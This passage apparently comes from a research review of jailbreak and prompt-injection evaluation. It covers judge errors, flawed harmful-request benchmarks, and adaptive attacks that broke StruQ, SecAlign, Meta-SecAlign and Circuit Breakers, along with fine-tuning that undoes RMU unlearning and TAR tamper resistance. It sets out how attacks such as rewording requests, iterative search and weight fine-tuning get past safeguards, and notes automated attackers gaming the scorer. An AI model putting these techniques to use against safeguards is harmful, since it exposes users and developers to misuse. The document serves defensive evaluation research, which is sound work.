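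Mu's results also show why accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's quality. Of the 330 replies in the second set, 73 were real successes, so a judge that called every reply a failure would be 78 percent accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, another set of tests, was 85.5 percent accurate, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false. The best judge, JADES, was 95.2 percent accurate and counted 3.9 percent of failures as successes. At that rate, 50 independent failed attempts per request would produce at least one false success on 86 percent of requests. This set contained no outright refusals, so the problem would be smaller for a chatbot that mostly refuses.

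### Are the test requests harmful?

The validity of an attack success rate also depends on whether the requests are actually harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues got the 0.83 result using Chu and colleagues' list of 160 supposedly harmful requests, which includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They checked ten requests listed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity and found that answering one would clearly have broken the rules, two were clearly acceptable, and seven were borderline. The rate of 0.83 therefore counts some harmless answers as successes. The requests that Nguyen and colleagues repeated were more plainly harmful, so their lower figure is better evidence that persistence overcomes refusals.

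Innocent requests on a list like Chu and colleagues' also reward a defense for refusing too much.

Souly and colleagues found similar faults in other collections, including questions that no model could answer without more information. For StrongREJECT, they chose 313 requests that major companies' models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. The replies are easy to check, but the set leaves out requests that need rare expertise, where a chatbot's help might matter most.

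Near-duplicate requests are another weakness. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) kept only 207 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, one of the most popular collections, after removing near-duplicates. A success rate measured on all 520 is therefore less certain than it would be with 520 distinct requests, and a defense that happens to handle one common topic well gets credit for it many times.

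Golchin and Wetter also argue that these collections rely on openly criminal wording that real attackers would avoid. They had a language model reword the requests to remove such cues while keeping the harmful aim, then tested ten models on each collection. The average attack success rate rose from 3.9 to 87.5 percent on AdvBench, from 10.6 to 79.1 percent on HarmBench, and from 3.5 to 88.1 percent on StrongREJECT.

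These averages don't show that the wording alone caused the refusals, because the rewording also moved the requests into different contexts. The same language model reworded the requests and judged the replies, although it agreed with a majority of three human experts on the safety of 90 out of 100 replies. Whatever caused the refusals, the low scores on the original requests were a poor basis for ranking the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both had attack success rates of zero on the original AdvBench requests. After the rewording, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of the ten models, 95.7 percent, and GPT-4o had the second lowest, 81.2 percent. On HarmBench, GPT-4o went from 0.5 percent to the highest rate of any model. A static test that puts several defenses close to zero gives little evidence about which is better.

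### One setting or many

An attack usually has several settings, and papers often report only the one that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers report every setting they tried, along with the best and average rates and two further measures:

variant sensitivity = (best rate − average rate) / best rate

union coverage = share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded

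They applied these measures to PAIR, in which a second language model refines the attack, and to bijection learning, which disguises requests by writing them in a code.

| Attack and target | Settings | Best | Average | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
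| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The average success rate across settings matters even if attackers will use the best one, because different settings succeed on different requests, as Maple and colleagues point out while accepting that the best rate is worth reporting. A developer who blocked only the best version of bijection learning on Llama would miss most of the requests that at least one version could get answered.

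Union coverage over 36 settings is a best-of-36 rate, so it rises with the number of attempts and accumulates the judge's false positives. Part of the increase from 81 to 100 percent could come from the extra attempts alone, and running the best setting 36 times would show how much. The average depends on which settings the researchers include, because adding ones that rarely work lowers it. Both measures are therefore most useful for comparing two defenses against the same list of settings.

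### What the remedies cost

Some remedies take little extra work. Researchers can state how many attempts they allowed, and if they saved every reply, they can plot the success rate against the number of attempts. They can remove duplicate requests with a simple program, and calculate Maple and colleagues' measures from tests they have already run. They can also rescore both techniques' saved replies with one well-tested judge at little expense. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. Sending unaltered requests as many times as the attack does takes more computing power but requires no new method.

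Measuring a judge's errors is expensive because people have to label the replies. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on 1,361 labelled replies, and a careful comparison needs separate labels for each pairing of a defense with an attack. If a judge wrongly flagged 10 out of 100 harmless replies from one pairing, its false positive rate for that pairing could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. Getting even that rough an estimate for every pairing of four defenses with ten attacks would take 4,000 labels, which would cost about $7,300 at the same price per label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* offers a cheaper option, a set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable. But their average accuracy on that set is still only 70 percent, and results from requests that are easy to judge may not hold for others.

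Testing many settings costs little on a small open model but a lot on a commercial one, so Maple and colleagues left out the leading commercial models. Old results often can't be recounted under a different rule for success because researchers rarely saved enough detail, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments.

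## Have jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses improved on one another?

Developers of language model defenses often build on an earlier defense and report a lower attack success rate. Two such lines of work, one on prompt injection and one on jailbreaks, have had enough outside testing to compare their successive defenses. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested defenses from both lines with adaptive attacks and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Their results refute several claims of robustness but don't settle most comparisons between defenses.

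### From StruQ to Meta-SecAlign

A language model normally receives an application's instruction and the outside text it must process as a single string. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this with early payphones, which carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice. Anyone who played the right tone could call for free, until engineers moved the signals to a separate channel. StruQ likewise separates instructions from data. A program puts them in different fields, marks the fields with reserved symbols, and deletes those symbols from the data so that an attacker can't fake a boundary. The team then trained a model to ignore instructions in the data, using both ordinary examples and examples with a stray instruction there.

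An earlier defense, Jatmo, had already cut attack success below 1 percent, but each Jatmo model could do only one task, while StruQ works for any task. On Llama, an open model from Meta, handwritten injections succeeded less than 2 percent of the time with StruQ in place. StruQ cut the success rate of TAP, in which a language model searches for a working injection, from 97 to 9 percent. It cut the success rate of GCG, the gradient-based attack from the last section, only from 97 to 58 percent, and the team said StruQ was not yet fully secure.

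Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, kept the separate fields and changed the training. Given an input x that contains an injection, StruQ's training makes the correct reply y_w more likely by minimising

L_StruQ = −log p(y_w | x)

A language model can write so many different replies that making one more likely has little effect on most others, including y_l, the reply that obeys the injection. SecAlign therefore uses the DPO loss, with y_w as the preferred reply and y_l as the rejected one, so training also makes y_l less likely. Nobody has to judge the replies, because each pair comes from two examples in an existing training set. SecAlign inserts the second example's instruction into the first one's data, then uses the first example's answer as y_w and the second's as y_l.

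The team compared the two defenses by applying both to the same two models and trying to make each model print a fixed word on 208 tasks. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) later retested both defenses on 40 of those tasks, using GCG and a new white-box attack that exploits the model's attention mechanism. The table gives attack success rates.

| Test | Defense | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
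|---|---|---|---|
| Original, strongest of three automated attacks | None | 89% | 97% |
| | StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| | SecAlign | 1% | 8% |
| Retest, GCG | StruQ | 70% | 57.5% |
| | SecAlign | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Retest, new attack | StruQ | 95% | 77.5% |
| | SecAlign | 75% | 20% |

SecAlign's inventors called it the first known method to keep the success rates of various prompt injections below 10 percent, but a new attack tested by Pandya and colleagues exceeded that rate. Against SecAlign on Llama, the attack succeeded 20 percent of the time when the attacker could add 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and 57.5 percent of the time with 25 tokens. SecAlign still beat StruQ in every comparison.

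The GCG rows give the fairest comparison, since the last two StruQ figures count a success if either of two attacks works. The size of the gap is still in some doubt, because Pandya and colleagues describe StruQ as starting from a model with no training in following instructions, whereas their SecAlign models had such training. SecAlign's inventors suspect that this training helps. But SecAlign also did better in the original comparison, which used the same starting models for both defenses.

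Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), who had all worked on SecAlign, found in *Meta-SecAlign* that the earlier defense could ruin a model's ability to act as an agent. They tested it on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model uses tools such as email and file storage. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 59.8 percent of the ordinary tasks without a defense and 6.2 percent with SecAlign. The original SecAlign paper had reported almost no loss of usefulness, but it had tested smaller models on single instructions.

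SecAlign's training examples always had the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty reply. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the training injections at the beginning. It also trains on the model's own answers instead of an outdated model's. With both changes, the model completed 84.5 percent of the tasks, more than the undefended model, which often failed to call its tools properly. The team could not explain that gain and did not see it on three other models, where usefulness fell by one or two points.

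Meta-SecAlign is only slightly more secure than SecAlign. Under an adaptive GCG attack, the success rate fell from 53.8 to 47.1 percent on the large model and from 28.8 to 20.7 percent on a small one. SecAlign scored better on AgentDojo's static attacks, 0 percent to Meta-SecAlign's 1.9, but it completes only 6 percent of its own tasks, so it can hardly carry out an attacker's. The claim of improvement is therefore strong for usefulness and modest for security. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links this whole family of training methods to shortcuts like SecAlign's and to refusals of innocent requests.

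### Refusal training, R2D2 and Circuit Breakers

The usual protection against jailbreaks is refusal training, which trains a model on examples of declining harmful requests. R2D2, a version of adversarial training for language models, trains the model against GCG attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed disrupting the model's internal processing when it starts to write something harmful.

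As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called representations. If h is the original model's representation of some text and h′ is the new model's, Circuit Breakers trains the new model to reduce

on harmful text: max( 0, cos(h, h′) )

on harmless text: ‖h − h′‖

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term makes the new model's state on harmful text unrelated to the state that produced the harmful reply, which usually stops the model from continuing. The second term keeps the model's behavior on harmless text the same. Because the training targets harmful output, whatever the prompt, Zou and colleagues expected the defense to work against attacks nobody had yet invented.

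Their original comparison used versions of Mistral-7B and requests from HarmBench. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Attack | Refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| AutoDAN (automated) | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| TAP, transferred from another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
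| PAIR (written by a language model) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Attacker alters the numbers that encode the input | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Attacker alters the model's internal state | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did better on two rows, one of them GCG, the attack it had trained against. Circuit Breakers did better on the rest and also scored higher on a test of general conversation, 7.53 out of 10 to R2D2's 6.00. But R2D2 had different training from the other two models, so the gap between the last two columns can't all be credited to the defenses. The comparison with refusal training is cleaner, because Zou and colleagues added Circuit Breakers to the refusal-trained model itself. On Llama-3-8B, adding it lowered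 the average from 38.1 to 3.8 percent.

Outside tests soon gave conflicting results. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the attack that alters the numbers encoding the input. Better settings raised its success rate from 15.7 to 57.2 percent on Mistral and from 9.6 to 51.7 percent on Llama. When they also checked 20 replies per request, the rate reached 100 percent on both. The same attack reached 100 percent on three models without Circuit Breakers, so the result does not show that Circuit Breakers is worse than any other defense. The attack also requires a copy of the model, and Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong for testing a company's closed model.

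A few months later, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) described a program that generates many nonsense strings to add to a harmful request. The paper tested the program against a version of Circuit Breakers rebuilt on an older Llama model. The program failed on all 100 requests in the first test and succeeded on 10 of 520 in a larger one. This was a good result for the defense, but nobody had designed the attack to defeat Circuit Breakers.

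### Twelve defenses retested

Nasr and colleagues, a team of 14 mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose twelve defenses to cover four approaches:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign change the model's training.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that look for attacks.
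- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Some of the testers had a stake in the results, but mostly one that gave them reason to want the defenses to hold. One had helped write StruQ, and another had written about Prompt Sandwiching.

For each defense, the team picked the attack they thought most likely to work and generally used the benchmark from the original paper. One type of attack used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. Another was a search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, up to 800 times. The team also used a gradient attack on RPO and ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked successful attacks by hand because the automated attackers sometimes exploited the scoring. Against StruQ, for example, one raised its score by repeating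 a phrase many times, without really testing the defense.

Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's static attacks, and the search raised it to 96 percent. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers and 98 percent of the time against RPO. Data Sentinel had reportedly missed almost no attacks, but the attacks in the retest got past it in every case. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, success rates rose from as low as about 1 percent on static attacks to more than 95 percent.

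The headline figures overstate how well Spotlighting worked against static attacks. In the detailed results, the success rate of static attacks was 1 percent when Spotlighting ran on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 28 percent, compared with 30 percent with no defense.

On 29 scenarios that people and the search both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favors people, since hundreds could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two succeeded less often than the search.

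### Which comparisons survive

The retest refutes the claim that any of these defenses is robust against a determined attacker. As the team acknowledged, it mostly doesn't show which defense is best. The team attacked StruQ with reinforcement learning on a task about printing a fixed word, and Meta-SecAlign with a search on AgentDojo. It didn't attack SecAlign, R2D2 or an ordinary refusal-trained model. Against the attack that beat Circuit Breakers every time, R2D2 might have held up at least as well, or it might have failed much sooner, so the retest neither confirms nor refutes the original ranking of the two.

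The contest results can't show whether PromptGuard helps. Against one version of Gemini, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 percent succeeded with it. PromptGuard only blocks inputs, so it can hardly have made the model easier to fool. The difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had.

The team ran the search on seven of the defenses with the same models and 80 AgentDojo scenarios, so those results come closer to a ranking. The last column shows the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed when it was not under attack.

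| Defense | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
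| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The ranking of defenses also depends on the model. Spotlighting did not help on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini it lowered the attack success rate from 75 to 47 percent, about as much as PIGuard did. This result is an exception to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that defenses which change the prompt add no robustness. With 80 scenarios, a 28-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios, although the results of the search vary a lot from run to run.

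The search beat Meta-SecAlign 96 percent of the time and the Llama model it came from 100 percent of the time, a difference of about three scenarios out of 80. Meta-SecAlign's large advantage on static attacks almost disappeared against the search.

Even this table isn't a fair ranking, because the attacker had different information about different defenses. The search received the filters' confidence scores as feedback. Against MELON on Llama, it succeeded 76 percent of the time without a description of the defense and 95 percent of the time with an exact one.

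A fair ranking would give attackers equal knowledge of each defense and equal time to adapt to it. It would use several types of attack and count the most successful one against each defense, since a defense may block only a particular type. The defenses would need to protect the same model on the same tasks, and that model would have to be capable enough for attacks to succeed when it is undefended. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), an undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo. It completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, so it was probably too weak to follow the attackers' instructions. The paper left it and its Meta-SecAlign version out of the main comparison.

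A comparison should also use a model that suits both defenses. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares a new defense with SecAlign on a reasoning model, but only in an appendix, because SecAlign's developers had said they did not design it for such models.

### Comparisons from 2026

Several teams have since tested defenses side by side. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, built a common platform and tested eight defenses, including Meta-SecAlign's training method and PIGuard, against the same static and adaptive attacks. Defenses that did well on one kind of task often did badly on another, and the adaptive attack got past many of them. The hardest injections to stop asked for the same kind of output as the user. If a user asks a question about a web page where an attacker has planted a false answer, the model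 has no stray instruction to ignore. Geng and colleagues describe this as disinformation and suggest it may be fundamentally difficult to stop.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares defenses on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the strongest attack on each defense rose from 21.7 percent with static attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. Adaptive attacks succeeded as much as 50 percent of the time against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, which were among the best defenses against static attacks. The researchers were promoting a rival defense, so they had little reason to test these three leniently, yet the attack success rates they report are far below those reported by Nasr and colleagues. Differences in the models and in the effort put into the attacks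 could both explain the lower rates.

How often attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeed depends heavily on the attacker's effort. In *PISmith* (2026), three search-based attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version succeeded on average 11, 16 and 21 percent of the time when only one attempt counted. An earlier attack trained by reinforcement learning reached 48 percent with one attempt and 70 percent with ten, and the paper's own attack did better still. TAP, the search that scored 11 percent, succeeded 84.6 percent of the time when another team later gave it 800 attempts against the same defense on different tests.

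That figure comes from *SecPO* (2026), the next defense in the StruQ line, by a team that overlaps with the earlier ones. *SecPO* trained the same Llama model with its own method and with Meta-SecAlign's, then ran three adaptive attacks on each version. The attacks succeeded 89.6 percent of the time on average against Meta-SecAlign and 10.5 percent against SecPO. Scores on six tests of usefulness averaged 47.5 percent for SecPO, 47.3 for Meta-SecAlign and 46.9 for the undefended model, and a second model gave similar results. The comparison is much better designed than most in the field because it keeps the model fixed, uses adaptive attacks and checks usefulness.

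SecPO changes both the loss function and the training attacks, adding adversarial training that Meta-SecAlign lacked, so the overall result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The gain is consistent with earlier work on image classifiers, where adversarial training was one of the few defenses to withstand adaptive attacks. But SecPO's developers ran these tests themselves, as SecAlign's developers did when they reported 1 and 8 percent.

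In August 2026, *LongPIBench* still described Meta-SecAlign as "widely regarded as state of the art", even though the search had beaten the larger version 96 percent of the time. The description may have been fair as a ranking against other defenses, but a reader choosing a defense could easily take it to mean that Meta-SecAlign was secure.

### What defenders can still claim

Defenders can reasonably reply to these results that most attackers are not experts with 800 attempts and a language model to help them. The SecAlign paper recommends its defense to anyone who only needs to stop handwritten injections, which never succeeded in the paper's tests. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The Meta-SecAlign paper now says that its model cannot resist strong adaptive attacks, so its developers and their critics now largely agree.

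Another reply is that a defense can force an attacker to make more attempts. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 attempts with no defense and 46 with PIGuard. On Llama, Meta-SecAlign raised the median from 14 to 37. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the effort required where many searches failed. An automated attacker may be able to make 30 extra attempts with little effort. The extra attempts matter more if the system can detect repeated failures and block the attacker.

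Defenders can also combine defenses. Meta-SecAlign's inventors describe filters and limits on an agent's actions as complements to their method. Adding PIGuard to Meta-SecAlign lowered the search's success rate from 96 to 64 percent. But PIGuard on the ordinary Llama model gave 61 percent, so Meta-SecAlign contributed nothing to that rate. It did raise the typical number of attempts from 45 to 93. Layers may be worth having for that reason, although Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got past every combination they tried. (Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a layered safeguard against jailbreaks, come up in a later section.)

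A different response is to stop relying on the model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes long campaigns of adaptive attacks in which every defense that depended on the model's judgment eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, though it had the narrower task of stopping certain information from getting out.

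CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to agents. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the program might read the bill from a file and then send the money. An instruction hidden in the file can't add a step that emails the user's contacts. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the program may do with it.

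Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their retest because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. Five of them had helped create CaMeL, but the reason is sound, because an attack that works by changing the agent's plan can't succeed if the plan is already fixed. Like the claim made for a certified image classifier, CaMeL's claim follows from its design and covers only a stated kind of attack. CaMeL offers no general protection against false information, for example, because an agent can follow its plan exactly and still report a lie it found on a web page.

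The main drawback of forbidding an agent to change its plan is lost flexibility. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change, so a defense that forbids it loses little there. The paper introduces 60 tasks that all require it and that include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. CaMeL, which had combined near-zero attack success with high usefulness on AgentDojo, was much less useful on these tasks. PIGuard and Protect AI blocked so many helpful instructions that the agents completed almost nothing. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let too many attacks through, even though the tests used only a static attack. Almost none of the ten defenses tested was both secure and useful enough to deploy.

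## What happens to a claim when the attacker can retrain the model?

Most of the attackers in the last section could only send text to a model that someone else was running. They can do much more with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer of such a model can't effectively limit access to it or filter its inputs and outputs. Users can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on their own examples. A few steps of fine-tuning, each a single update to the weights, can be enough to remove ordinary refusal training.

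A low attack success rate measured with prompts is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe from attackers who can retrain it. Researchers have proposed two kinds of safeguard that might work better against such attackers. Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so that a jailbreak can't elicit it. Tamper resistance is meant to keep a safeguard working after fine-tuning.

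### Unlearning with RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing it from models (unlearning). The test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Each has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25 percent. To avoid publishing dangerous information, experts wrote questions about knowledge close to what an attacker would need. The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

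The method is best known as RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning, though Li and colleagues first called it CUT. It uses a "forget" set of text on dangerous subjects and a "retain" set of ordinary text. If h(x) is the original model's internal representation of text x, and h′(x) is the new model's, training minimises

average over forget text of ‖h′(x) − (h(x) + c·v)‖² + α · average over retain text of ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖²

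The first term pushes the model's internal state on dangerous text in the direction v, by a distance set by c. In CUT, v is the difference between the model's state when told it is a novice at a subject and its state when told it is an expert. The RMU version that others later tested pushes towards random noise instead. The second term, weighted by α, keeps everything else the same, as in Circuit Breakers.

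Li and colleagues compared CUT with three earlier unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. MMLU is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |

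CUT easily outperformed the baselines, but they weren't well suited to the task. SCRUB and SSD came from image classification, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them, though they did search for good settings for all three. CUT also removed more than it should have, lowering the model's score on ordinary virology questions from 52.4 to 22.9 percent.

Two further tests suggested that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states could recover the answers only slightly better than chance, so Li and colleagues concluded that CUT did not merely hide the information. They also tried the GCG attack on a larger model, using one question from each subject. It broke the original version in under 50 steps but still failed on the unlearned version after 2,500. In a third test, however, fine-tuning restored the computer security score. They reported this and said that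 their method was for closed models, which users reach only through a company's service.

### Removed or only hidden?

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the released RMU model with full access to its weights and to the original model. They compared it with NPO, a general-purpose unlearning method, and with refusal training by DPO on the same subjects. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the unprotected model scored 64.4 percent, and on MMLU, where it scored 58.1 percent.

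| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Adversarial text added to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Changes to the model's internal state | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| MMLU, no attack | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model advanced virology, so nearly all of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The first row of attacks also shows why GCG had seemed to fail. RMU adds noise to the model's internal state. This noise disrupts standard GCG, much as a hidden gradient disrupts PGD on an image classifier, but a modified version of GCG worked.

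Without an attack, RMU and refusal training scored about the same on dangerous questions, but RMU was easier to reverse in all three tests. RMU preserved more general knowledge and better resisted attempts to read answers from the model's internal layers. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, all three methods lost their effect completely. Some attacked models chose the right multiple-choice answers but could not hold a conversation, so these scores may overstate how much help an attacker would get.

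Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. Fine-tuning on the forgotten subject can't settle the question by itself, because it might teach the model the material again. Deeb and Roger therefore used facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all of the facts, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Their measure was

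recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from a model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three methods tested, including RMU. This slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scored 65 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 57 percent, which is still about four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

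A low recovery rate would have been harder to interpret, because a model could hide each fact separately in a way this retraining doesn't undo. Deeb and Roger also taught a model invented birthdays and then applied unlearning to them. The recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three methods. A developer who tests unlearning only on newly taught facts could therefore think it works much better than it does.

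### The claim for TAR

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took on the attacker that RMU's developers had set aside. Their method, TAR, begins with an unlearning step similar to RMU, then uses a form of adversarial training in which the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input. It minimises

λ₁ · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

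Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them for 64 steps. L_TR falls as the fine-tuned model becomes more uncertain about what comes next in dangerous text. L_retain penalises damage to ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ are coefficients that set how much each term counts. An earlier idea was to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. In the team's experiments, this slowed the attacker for a few steps, after which fine-tuning worked normally.

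The TAR paper's abstract claimed that attackers "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The team tested up to 28 attacks, the longest lasting 5,000 steps. An undefended Llama model scored 70.5 percent on the biology section of WMDP. RMU cut this to 31.2 percent, but the score averaged 64.9 percent after 26 fine-tuning attacks. With TAR, the score was 28.1 percent before the attacks and 35.2 percent after them. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3 to 54.7 percent, while RMU lowered it to 65.8 percent.

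A lead of 30 points is large, but an average over 26 attacks is an odd measure of security because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR's resistance varied against kinds of fine-tuning that use less compute by adjusting only a small number of weights.

### How far small changes moved the results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR on the model its developers had released. For most tests they used the newer of two versions, as the developers had asked. They had full access to the weights but attacked the model only by fine-tuning, which TAR was meant to resist.

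Qi and colleagues first reran three of the original attacks on TAR with the original code, five times each, changing only the random seed. Two of these attacks had reportedly failed completely, and the third had reached a score of about 45 percent. The new runs produced a range of scores that included those figures, so the original results had not been misreported. But for each attack, the best of the five runs scored above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score. Each run took 1,000 steps, so the five runs together took no more than the 5,000 steps that TAR had supposedly withstood.

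Using a standard training program instead of the TAR team's own made the attacks more reliable, as did a small change to the training schedule. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's resistance came from very large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which probably damaged the model before it could recover the knowledge. When they kept the training stable, most of the protection disappeared. TAR had mainly interfered with the attacker's training method, as with many defenses for image classifiers.

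The test format also affected the results. TAR's first released version scored about 25 percent on biology in the usual WMDP format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers, the model scored above 45 percent without any fine-tuning. The TAR team had meanwhile found that the retain set mistakenly included biology text. The second version, trained without that text, did not have this weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is.

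Other tests showed a much greater loss of usefulness than the original paper had reported.

| Test | No defense | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

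In the last two rows, a higher score is worse. TAR removed some knowledge of biological weapons but made the model more willing to answer other harmful requests, perhaps because the new training partly undid its earlier training to refuse.

Qi and colleagues also retested RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal state on harmful text towards noise. Its developers' code always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the order, the worst of five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model at two of the learning rates they tested.

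### A false claim or a narrow one

TAR's claim that attackers could not remove the safeguard was false as stated, because the safeguard failed within TAR's own threat model. Qi and colleagues did not refute the separate claim that TAR resists fine-tuning better than RMU, since they did not run the same tests on RMU and some attacks on TAR still failed often. TAR probably makes a single careless attempt less likely to work, but it made the model so much worse at mathematics that few people would want to use it.

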